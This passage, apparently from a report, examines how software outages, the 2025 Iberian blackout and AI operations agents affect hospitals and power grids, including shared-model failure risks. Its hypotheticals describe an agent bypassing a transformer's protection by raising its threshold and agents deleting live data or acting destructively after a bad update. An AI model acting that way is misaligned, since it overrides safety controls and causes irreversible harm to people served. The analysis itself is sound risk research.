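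The comparison is incomplete because a highway department can announce a bridge closure and arrange a detour, while a bad patch causes an outage without warning. The people who lose service also often didn't choose to hurry. A bank that patches quickly lowers the risk of a breach for itself and its customers, but if the patch is bad, a shop that can't take payments that day loses money too.

Steinhauer's expected peak also depends on companies removing flaws faster than they add them. That may happen in old software that rarely changes. But Walker reports that AI also lets engineers write code much faster, which makes it harder for reviewers to keep up. If much of the new code has flaws, the rush could last for years.

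Both views are probably partly right. Companies can't leave serious flaws open while they test every patch for weeks, so some extra outages are acceptable. But they can still limit, to some extent, how far a bad patch spreads. A bank could install an urgent patch first on systems that attackers can reach from the internet, and take longer over internal ones. A provider with two separate gateways could patch one and watch it for a few hours before patching the other, though the second would stay exposed during that time.

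Companies may eventually ask AI agents to install patches as well as find the flaws. This would ease the staff shortage that led Bank of America to hire so many contractors, and agents could run some of the patch tests that people now skip. It would also let companies change live systems even faster. None of the explanations for the November outages involves an agent installing a patch, so the outages don't show whether agents would make fewer mistakes than hurried engineers.

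## How a computer outage reaches patients

When Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026, NHS hospitals lost one of their main ways to communicate, but most of their patient records and medical systems appear to have kept working. A faulty security update that crashed Windows computers in July 2024 disrupted records and bookings at most family doctors' practices in England. Ordinary software caused both failures, but they help in judging how an operations agent's mistake could affect patients.

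### Which work can move to paper

A failure can block care even when the medical software is working. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that users could not log in to Worcestershire County Council's portals for adult and children's social care during the Microsoft outage, because the emails that confirm their identity did not arrive. The council asked people to telephone with urgent safeguarding referrals.

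Most hospital systems have some fallback, meaning another way of doing essential work when a service fails.

| System | What staff can use instead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Emergency accounts stored on the hospital's own computers | No help if the records system has failed too |
| Email and referrals | Telephone and text messages | Calls take longer and may leave no written record |
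| Patient records | Paper notes and recent printouts | Allergies, history and old results may be missing |
| Laboratory and imaging | Results by telephone, scans viewed at the scanner | Slow, and doctors may be unable to see earlier scans |
| Prescriptions | Handwritten prescriptions | No automatic warning about allergies or interactions |
| Ambulance dispatch | Telephone, radio and written call cards | Hard to keep track of many vehicles at once |

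How long a health service can work on paper during an outage depends largely on the number of patients. A small clinic can write prescriptions by hand for a day or more. A large laboratory would probably struggle within hours, because its staff would have to telephone results that software normally delivers to the wards. Ambulance controllers might manage on a quiet night but fall behind on a busy one.

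Working on paper can also cause errors. A pharmacist may misread a handwritten dose, or a doctor may prescribe a drug without seeing an allergy warning. When the computers return and someone types in the notes, they may leave out a dose that a patient has already had, and the next nurse may give it again. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that hospitals often prepare poorly for working without computers and that studies link such periods to more medical errors. But they also say there is little general evidence on how much these periods harm patients.

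### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to millions of Windows machines at once, and a programming error made them crash in a common-cause failure.

CrowdStrike released a repair, but technicians had to install it by hand on each affected computer. An operations agent might have found the fault quickly, but it could not have repaired the crashed machines over the network.

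In England the outage disrupted EMIS, a system that GP practices use for records and appointments. The NHS switched to paper records, handwritten prescriptions and telephones, according to Reuters' *England's health bookings system down but emergency services working, NHS says*. Some treatments cannot be given without computers. Devlin (2024), in *IT outage will continue to affect NHS services for days, minister warns*, reported that the Royal Surrey trust cancelled radiotherapy appointments. It was one of five NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, to declare a critical incident. The outage also affected a third of drug deliveries to pharmacies in England.

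Systems came back at different times, even within one health service. The Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Global IT outage health service update* reports that the main patient record was working again by about 9 a.m. on the Friday. Endoscopy images were not back until 6 p.m., and the last trust recovered its staff rosters on Saturday afternoon.

The effects on patients lasted longer than the fault. ITV News' *NHS warns of ‘delays’ as services recover from CrowdStrike IT outage* (2024) quoted the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, which said GPs faced a "considerable backlog" and could not resume normal service immediately. Suppose a practice usually sees 200 patients a day, sees only 120 on the day of the outage, and can see ten extra patients a day afterwards. It would need eight working days to see the 80 it missed.

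The number of patients affected is uncertain. *NHS IT outages disrupt 274,620 patient interactions* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the July 2024 outage disrupted 12,528 patient interactions, based on freedom-of-information requests to NHS England and five large trusts. The figure deserves some caution, because the 274,620 in the article's headline is a count of IT incidents in 2025, not patient interactions.

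### Measuring the disruption from outside

Tully and colleagues had better data on American hospitals. They were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware, so they had records from the two weeks before the update.

The researchers tested each hospital's internet addresses every three hours and counted how many responded. They recorded a disruption when the count differed from its usual level by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also contacted the interfaces that let outside programs request patient records.

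The two methods together detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Address scans alone identified 460 of these, record interfaces alone identified 206, and both identified 93. The small overlap may mean that the methods detect different kinds of failure, or that some of the 460 were false alarms, since a count can vary that much by chance. The interface results are harder to explain by chance, because interface failures averaged six a day in the two weeks before the update and reached 128 on the day itself.

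Four researchers then examined 1,098 disrupted services to work out what each one did. They classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing scans and health records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half, including donation pages and software still in testing, were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

Most of the disruption was short. Tully and colleagues report that 321 services (58.1%) recovered within six hours and 43 (7.8%) were out for more than 48 hours. A correction, *Errors in Results* (2025), gives the same figures. But these figures probably count hospitals rather than services, because the percentages imply a total of about 553, the number of hospitals that the address scans identified. Half of the organisations whose record interfaces failed had them back within about five hours. All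 these times are approximate because the scans were hours apart.

The method can't show whether the disruption harmed anyone. If a fetal monitoring service stops responding for four hours, midwives might watch the monitors at the bedside instead, or someone might miss a warning. The researchers had no confirmation from hospital staff that an unresponsive system was also unusable inside the building, and they inferred CrowdStrike's role from the timing. But they could easily have missed failures in cloud services or behind firewalls, and their data came largely from hospitals that use Epic, a brand of patient-record software. The 34% is therefore a rough estimate for those hospitals, not a national count.

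### The NHS during the Microsoft outage

The failure in November 2026, which began in Microsoft's network gateways, mostly affected communication. Whittaker reports in *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* that Guy's and St Thomas' in London could not send or receive email but said procedures were going ahead, and that Leeds Teaching Hospitals said its clinical systems were unaffected. The NHS used "other IT systems or paper records" where necessary, according to a spokesperson quoted in an AFP report published by Arab News.

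It is less clear whether hospitals cancelled operations. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament on Monday 16 November, "We're not aware of any delays in the NHS," according to Quinn's *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims*. But unnamed sources had told Bloomberg that the NHS rescheduled some operations because managers and clinical staff could not communicate normally, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026) reported. IBTimes Australia later wrote that hospitals had cancelled some operations, but gave no source.

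These accounts are compatible, because a hospital could postpone an operation without the minister hearing about it within three days. Some operations probably were postponed, but nobody in these reports gave a number. The opposition's figure of at least 47 trusts with difficulties doesn't help much in estimating one, since a trust could have difficulties without postponing any treatment.

The evidence that referrals were slower is somewhat better. The GMB union said that staff answering 999 and 111 calls (111 is the non-emergency health line) could not pass on patients' details normally, creating a "massive backlog". A union has a reason to emphasise pressure on its members, but the GMB also said that life-threatening call-outs appeared unaffected, which makes its account more credible. Some trusts in south-east England separately reported problems with referral correspondence, according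 to HeadTopics' *Microsoft outage disrupts NHS, councils and police across southern England*. IBTimes Australia's claim that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals is more serious, but again has no source.

*UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage* (Marshall, 2026) reported that pharmacies had trouble because they could not use NHS email to contact GP practices. A pharmacist who needs to check a dose with a doctor may have to delay the prescription. Some GP practices also asked patients to telephone or visit instead of sending messages online, according to UA.News' *Microsoft outage affects NHS and UK police*. Patients and pharmacists were then using the same telephone lines, so reaching a practice by phone may have become slow too.

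Unity Health Toronto, a hospital group, also lost email but said patient care was unaffected, according to The Canadian Press' *Toronto hospitals and services recover email access after global Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). IBTimes Australia reports that Unity Health declared a "code grey", which signals an infrastructure failure. Hospitals can declare one as a precaution, so this doesn't contradict the group's statement about patient care.

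### Why emergency calls kept working

Emergency calls probably kept working because they arrive by telephone, and the systems for answering them and sending ambulances did not seem to need Microsoft's email service. This is an inference from which services failed and which did not. Hampshire police said they could still answer emergency and non-emergency calls, although their online reporting forms were down. Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage* claims that the outage affected calls to emergency services, but does not say where or how.

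An outage can strain emergency services even when their dispatch systems work. In July 2024 the NHS knew of no direct effect on 999, but Devlin reported that demand for ambulances surged when people struggled to use the NHS app. An outage that closed GP practices for several days could overload ambulance services in the same way.

Northern Ireland's health service does not rely mainly on Microsoft, according to *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026). This may have helped it during the Microsoft outage in November 2026, but it had a serious failure of another kind in September 2025, when IT systems went down at the Southern Trust, which runs Craigavon and Daisy Hill hospitals. There was no sign of a cyberattack. The trust postponed planned care and sent ambulances to other trusts, according to the Department of Health (Northern Ireland)'s *Written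 Ministerial Statement* (2025). Healthcare Management's *Trust restores IT systems but surgeries and appointments remain cancelled* reported that most planned operations and outpatient appointments were cancelled. A local outage that reaches clinical systems can disrupt a hospital's care far more than a worldwide email outage.

### Evidence on deaths

The best study connecting hospital computer failures to deaths concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) combines a database of attacks on American hospitals with insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

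The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had already left. The first group would have a higher death rate even without an attack, because very ill patients tend to stay longer. The gap in death rates was about 4 percentage points at attacked hospitals and about 2.8 points at similar hospitals that were not under attack. The difference of about 1.2 points is the estimated effect of the attack.

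After adjusting for differences between patients and their admissions, Neprash and colleagues estimated that an attack raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points. The average rate was 3.74%, so this is an increase of about a third, or roughly 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack began. A second comparison, with hospitals that were attacked later, gave an increase of 1.40 points.

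The estimate hardly changed when the researchers accounted for age and existing illness, so sicker patients are less likely to explain the result. But the main estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Excluding two large attacks that each hit several hospitals lowers the estimate to 1.15 points, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the second comparison still is.

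These results may not apply well to short accidental outages. Ransomware can disable many systems at once. McGlave and colleagues quote a worker at Universal Health Services, a hospital chain attacked in 2020, who said doctors could not see X-rays or CT scans. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals work without their systems for more than 24 days on average, whereas most of the hospitals in the CrowdStrike study by Tully and colleagues recovered within hours. McGlave and colleagues also found larger effects in particularly severe attacks, which suggests that a brief failure would usually do less harm. It would therefore be wrong to apply the one-third increase to all 759 hospitals in the CrowdStrike study.

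Even malicious attacks vary widely in how much they disrupt care. American hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) reports that infected hospitals had only about 6% fewer admissions during the week of the 2017 attack.

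One way a shared outage could be worse than a ransomware attack is that it could also disable nearby hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals took in most of the patients an attacked hospital could not treat. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, linked an attack to disruption in neighbouring emergency departments, but Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. If a faulty update or an agent's mistake disables every hospital in a city, ambulances may have nowhere better to go, and a failure of a few hours could do more harm than its length suggests.

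### What a fallback needs and how to test it

A fallback must not depend on the system it replaces. An emergency telephone list stored in Outlook may be unavailable during an email outage, and a backup computer running Falcon could have crashed along with the others in 2024. Telephones may not be independent either. Quinn reports that Britain will replace its traditional landline network with digital lines by 31 January 2027. If a hospital's new telephones use the same internet connection as its computers, one fault could disable both.

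Staff also need recent information about their patients. Every few hours, a hospital could save each inpatient's medicines, allergies and latest results to a computer that works without the network, and print them when an outage begins. An operations agent that manages the hospital's servers should not have permission to change or delete these copies, which could otherwise be lost along with the live data, as backups were at PocketOS.

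Many GP practices can't build such a copy themselves because a supplier runs their records system. After the CrowdStrike outage, the British Medical Association therefore asked EMIS and NHS England for a better backup.

Someone on every shift must have the authority to switch to paper and postpone less urgent work. In July 2024, GP practices in Northern Ireland postponed such work and dealt with clinically urgent patients first. Waiting for a senior manager to approve the switch could waste the first hour of the outage, especially if the manager usually gives approval by email.

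Talking through an imaginary outage with staff is a cheap and safe way to find gaps in a plan, but it probably won't reveal that the ward printer needs the network or that nobody knows the password for the emergency account. A hospital has to disconnect a real system to find such faults. It could begin with one outpatient clinic on a quiet day, ready to reconnect the computers if a patient is at risk, and later try a ward at night, when fewer staff are available.

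The test should measure whether staff followed the plan and how well the work was done, for example by timing how long an urgent blood result takes to reach the ward and counting the handwritten prescriptions a pharmacist has to query. It should continue until staff have typed the paper notes back into the system and a second person has checked the entries for missing or repeated doses.

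## Power grids: the Iberian blackout of 2025 and agents in the control room

Hospitals that lose their computers can often switch to telephones and paper, but a long power cut can disable the telephones too. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

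The European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E, convened 49 experts to investigate the blackout, and they published a 472-page final report in March 2026. Their press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that does not include AI. The blackout is still relevant to operations agents because automatic equipment made it worse by acting within seconds and without anyone's approval.

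### How operators control voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a line. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). If the voltage rises too far, it can break down insulation and destroy equipment.

Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power stations can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when needed.

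Spanish rules required large conventional power stations to help control the voltage. Several did less than required, for which the rules set no financial penalty. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. For example, a solar farm producing 100 megawatts (MW) might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10 units, and the voltage would rise even if it was already too high.

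Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error. Operators elsewhere in Europe keep 400-kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which a station could disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some stations and zero for others.

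### From oscillations to collapse

Shortly after noon, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between areas. Investigators traced the first, from 12:03 to 12:08, to unstable electronic converters in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The oscillations had also caused dips in voltage, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had to connect the rest manually.

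The voltage then began to rise quickly. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Some rooftop solar systems switched off because of the high voltage. The large disconnections began less than a minute later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
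| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection to the last.

### How protective equipment spread the failure

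Each disconnection made sense locally. High voltage can ruin a transformer, so its protective equipment disconnects it. But the plants behind the transformer had been absorbing reactive power. Without them, the voltage rose at other plants, and their protective equipment disconnected them too. AWS's health checks had a similar effect in October 2025, when they removed working servers and left the others with more traffic than they could carry.

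Some plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. The panel found that some protection systems were set to disconnect plants at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and that some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. According to pv magazine, the panel could not find the cause of other disconnections because data was missing. It is therefore unclear whether the grid would have survived if every plant had followed the rules. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

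The grid's emergency defences also worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power. When power stations fail, the frequency of the current falls, and automatic equipment cuts off some customers so that demand matches supply. This could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. It may even have added to the problem, because cutting off customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, warns that such schemes can make high voltage worse.

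*Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, credits the automatic separation of the peninsula from the rest of the European grid with keeping the lights on elsewhere. Unlike disconnecting a single plant, which passed the problem to neighbouring plants, this separation contained the failure because the rest of Europe could manage without Spain's exports.

Some commentators blamed renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning turbines to resist changes in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects both explanations. It quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia would not have kept the grid synchronised, which is fairly strong evidence against the inertia explanation. The role of renewables is more mixed, because they could have helped to control the voltage but the rules did not require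 them to.

### Restarting the grid, and the effects on other services

A power station needs electricity to run its pumps and controls, so most stations cannot restart by themselves. Operators begin with a few "black-start" stations that can, or bring in power from a neighbouring grid. Spain's operators did both, but some black-start stations failed to start. Attempts to restart Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas from within also failed, so those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

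The blackout disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula. The loss of telecommunications slowed the restart, because voice systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies whose staff needed to coordinate it. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks.

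A hospital with a diesel generator could keep its operating theatres and ventilators running through such a blackout, but it might not be able to phone a patient's family doctor or call in staff who travel by train. Ambulances could also get stuck at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

*Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports a warning from the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. A full test is hard because no operator can black out a country to practise restarting its grid. The panel proposed realistic tests of black-start stations and joint exercises at least every three years.

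### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, blamed the power companies for the blackout. In June 2025 it recommended reviewing protection settings to prevent further "incorrect" disconnections and creating a system that would require companies to meet their voltage control duties.

The power companies blamed Red Eléctrica. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, which found that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled to run on 28 April than on any other day in 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. EPRI says it does not assign blame, and its finding is useful despite the funding because Red Eléctrica could easily disprove it from its own schedules if it were wrong. A speaker in a parliamentary inquiry also said that Iberdrola and other companies had warned of abnormal voltages before the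 blackout, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house.

Both sides could be right, since Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few stations to control the voltage, and some of those stations may have done less than the rules required. In April 2026 the CNMC opened one "very serious" case against Red Eléctrica and 19 "serious" ones over plants belonging to five companies, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by December there were three very serious cases, against Iberdrola, ANAT and Red Eléctrica's parent company, and that the regulator had calculated its first fines for minor infringements.

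These cases will not settle who caused the blackout. The CNMC (2026) says that the conduct under investigation does not by itself mean that a company caused it, and that some of the conduct took place on other days. Red Eléctrica may have to pay up to €60 million, according to Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026). The CNMC will decide that case last and expects to close about fifty others in March 2027, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

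The regulator's part is also in dispute. It took almost five years to approve a rule that lets renewable plants control voltage. According to Diario Córdoba's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026), Joan Groizard, the state secretary for energy, told the inquiry that companies with money at stake had slowed the approval down, and that the existing rules were clear enough if companies had obeyed them. His claim about the existing rules is hard to accept in full, because the panel found that the rules for conventional stations did not specify how quickly they should respond to changes in voltage.

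Diario Córdoba also writes that the European panel held the power companies responsible, but the panel stated that its report does not allocate liability. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists employees of both Red Eléctrica and the CNMC among the panel's members. Their membership is a good reason to leave the question of blame to someone else. It casts little doubt on the technical findings, because experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel.

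### What AI does in utilities

AI in a utility may only forecast the next day's demand or sunshine. It may also advise controllers to start another power station, or it may open a switch or valve itself. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes AI in infrastructure as mainly supporting monitoring, maintenance and decisions. Many of its examples are inspection machines, such as drones for transmission towers and robots for water pipes. A drone that misses a crack in a tower could contribute to a later failure, but it can't cut off a city's power itself.

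Much of the automation in a control room is not AI in this sense. The equipment that disconnected the Spanish plants followed fixed thresholds. EPRI says that operators typically also have software that simulates, often every five or ten minutes, what would happen if a line or power station failed. The public reports on the blackout do not document which of these tools Red Eléctrica had or how well they worked. Outsiders would find an AI adviser just as hard to judge unless utilities had to record its advice and publish it after a failure.

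### Why mistakes differ from those in a cloud

Power failures can damage equipment on the grid and at customers' sites, whereas a faulty command in a cloud can delete data but rarely breaks the machines. Repsol, an oil company, says the blackout damaged its refineries. It is suing Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for €120 million and names Red Eléctrica as jointly liable, according to Sur in English's *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*. In 2016, a 12-minute power cut stopped a refinery owned by Repsol's subsidiary Petronor. Fuel solidified inside it, and equipment and valves could not be used normally when the power returned.

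Grid operators also have much less time to respond than cloud operators. Microsoft could hold undelivered email in a queue for 48 hours during its November 2026 outage, but a grid has to match supply and demand continuously. On 28 April, an operator who noticed the first large disconnection had 22 seconds before Spain and Portugal started to lose synchronization with the rest of the European grid. An agent that stopped to ask for approval would almost certainly have received an answer too late.

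Undoing a mistake is harder as well. An agent that disconnects a power station can't immediately reconnect it, because the station must first match the grid's frequency and timing, and by then the grid may have collapsed. Other utilities have the same problem. If an agent adds too much chlorine to drinking water, correcting the dose does not affect the water already on its way to people's homes.

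### The joint guidance on AI in industrial control

Nine government agencies published joint guidance on these risks, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the group, with partners including agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The guidance is not law, but the EU's AI Act puts legal duties on suppliers and users of some AI safety components in utilities.

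CISA and its partners accept that AI can make infrastructure more efficient, but they say owners and operators must manage risks that include drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the system it describes has changed. A model trained on data from before Spanish households installed many solar panels could underestimate how quickly the grid's voltage rises when those panels switch off. Engineers might not notice the error until an unusual day, because the model would still be right on most ordinary days.

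The other risk is that AI bypasses a safety process. Suppose a transformer keeps disconnecting because of short voltage spikes, and an agent stops the interruptions by raising the threshold at which the transformer's protection acts. The next long spike could then destroy the transformer. A sensible precaution is to keep the protection in a separate device that the agent can't adjust. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that also discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

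A separate device would stop an agent from burning out a transformer, but devices of this kind also spread the failure during the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Engineers therefore have to choose their settings with the whole grid in mind, which is difficult when hundreds of companies own the equipment.

### Research on agents that interact

A grid could eventually have thousands of agents buying, selling and storing electricity for different owners. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes four ways this might go wrong in an imagined smart grid: trading agents all follow the same signal, agents keep prices high without agreeing to do so, markets where different kinds of agents interact become chaotic, and agents develop their own ways of communicating.

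Agents that follow the same signal can endanger a grid even if none makes a mistake from its owner's point of view. Suppose 200 agents each control a 10 MW solar farm, and all of them stop production when the price falls below zero. The grid loses 2,000 MW at once, about as much as in the three large disconnections in Spain combined.

Darius and colleagues built these scenarios from earlier research and did not test agents on a real or simulated grid. Their work therefore gives reasons to think such failures are possible, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are. Some real evidence for the shared-signal problem comes from cases without AI. EPRI reports that market schedule changes at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations because many plants adjust their output together. The panel recommended smoothing such changes, and a limit on how quickly plants can change output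 would also restrain AI traders.

An experiment could run trading agents in a grid simulator, then replace them with fixed rules and compare the voltage swings. The simulator should include protective equipment, because one that tracked only prices could miss the point at which a sharp change in output causes that equipment to disconnect plants.

### The case for agents where people are too slow

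Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching human control to the task. The right-hand column below applies their four arrangements to the Iberian blackout.

| Arrangement | Where they would use it | Possible use on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone within set limits | Stopping electrical cascades | Connecting shunt reactors as the voltage climbs |
| AI acts, and a person can override it | Maintenance and steady operation | Adjusting the voltage during the morning |
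| A person approves each action | Restoring service | Reconnecting a region after the collapse |
| A person sets the goals and limits | Crisis management | Deciding which areas get power first |

The case for automation in the top row is strong. Reactors that could have lowered the voltage were available, but people could not connect them in time, and the panel recommended automatic control. A fixed rule could do this without an AI agent, by connecting a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a threshold for a second or two. EPRI says such automatic schemes are effective but not widespread in Spain. An agent built on a language model would probably be less predictable than a fixed rule and too slow. In the SREGym tests of cloud repairs, Codex and Claude Code took six to twelve minutes on average.

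More specialised AI could act in milliseconds and might handle combinations of events that no fixed rule covers. But Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI struggles with situations unlike those in its training data, and Europe had never had a blackout of this kind. AI may therefore lack useful examples of the emergencies in which people are too slow to help. Engineers could train it on simulated failures, but that could have prepared it for this blackout only if they had thought to simulate this kind of failure.

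Speed can also do harm before an emergency. EPRI reports that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and cautions that rapid switching can outpace the software that predicts its effects. An agent could make a hundred changes in a few minutes, each reasonable at the time, and leave operators without reliable information about the state of the grid. It would need a limit on how often it could act and a new simulation between actions.

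Language-model agents seem more useful in the hours and months before a failure than during one. The voltage had been unusually variable since about 9 a.m., so an agent would have had more than three hours to warn that few power stations were available to control it. It could also have suggested options that people overlooked. EPRI observes that in their public account of the oscillations, the investigators discussed starting gas plants, which takes too long, but did not explain why hydroelectric plants stayed off.

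An even safer task for an agent would be to compare the protection settings of thousands of plants with the rules and list the plants that would disconnect too early. The agent would need only permission to read the settings, and an engineer could check each result before anyone changed the equipment. Companies would first have to share their data, and some did not share all of it even after the blackout.

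## When many operators depend on the same AI model

Organisations that share no servers could still have outages at the same time if their operations agents use the same AI model, receive the same update or call the same tool. This would be a common-cause failure. Older automation carried less of this risk because engineers at each organisation wrote many rules for their own systems, so a bad rule at a bank did not affect a hospital. The same AI model can make repair decisions at both. Outage records do not yet show AI agents at separate organisations failing together, so the evidence comes from calculations, tests of models and simulations.

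### The same average risk, with and without a shared cause

Suppose twenty operators each have a 1% chance of a serious agent error in any month. The table compares a case where these errors are independent with one where a tenth of each operator's risk comes from a cause that affects all twenty at once, such as a bad model update.

| | Independent errors | One tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
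| Chance that a given operator fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures a month | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18.2% | 16.6% |
| Chance that all twenty fail | 10^-40 | About 0.1% |

No operator could tell from its own record whether the shared cause existed. The group would probably not notice either, because even with a shared cause, the chance of a joint failure is only 0.1% a month, which gives the group a 94% chance of going five years without one. At that rate, a group would have a joint failure about once every 83 years on average, but a hundred such groups would have about one a year in total.

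Twenty failures at once would probably do more harm than twenty spread over several years, because the operators could not help one another the way neighbouring hospitals help when one loses its computers. The one-tenth share is an illustration, and the real share is unknown.

### Why adding more agents does not help

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove a general version of this in the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They split the harm from each agent in a given period into a shared part and an individual part. The shared part is zero unless a common shock occurs, which happens with probability p and causes an average harm of M per agent. The individual part averages μ and is independent of the shock and of other agents' errors.

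They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst periods, for example the worst 5%. If the shock occurs in no more than 5% of periods, the harm per agent approaches this value as the number of agents grows:

M × p / 0.05 + μ

In the paper's example, M is 1, p is 3% and μ is 0.15. The shock therefore occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of periods, and the average harm per agent across that worst 5% is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The average over all periods is only 0.18. Without the shock, individual errors would average out in a large group, and harm per agent would approach 0.15 even in the worst periods. Adding agents does not reduce the harm per agent from the shock.

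The theorem is sound and resembles established results about loan portfolios, but it applies to anything that organisations share, including an ordinary software update. The theorem assumes a common shock exists and can't show how often AI models cause one. Nagaraj and Lee call all their parameter values illustrative. They also point out that a group of agents may have had one shared failure or none in its history, which makes p very hard to estimate.

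### A group of agents that change code

Nagaraj and Lee apply the theorem to agents that can edit, merge and release code and that all share one model and one set of release tools. The common shock is either a model update that worsens every agent's judgement or a software package that an attacker has corrupted. Engineers can reverse some of the harm, such as a faulty release, but not the deletion of a live database.

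In their illustrative example of irreversible harm, each agent has a 1% chance of taking a destructive action in a normal period and a 50% chance during a shock. If the shock again has a probability of 3%, about 30% of agents on average take a destructive action in the worst 5% of periods. If only a tenth of the agents have received the bad update, that share falls to about 4%. This supports rolling out updates gradually, but the benefit lasts only if someone notices the problem before the other agents get the update.

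Agents that run the same model can share a weakness, and shared credentials could then let a compromise spread from one agent to the next. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. With an average of two, it can reach about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into four equal groups with separate credentials limits it to about 20% of all agents, provided it starts in only one group. These figures assume random links between agents, which real systems are unlikely to have.

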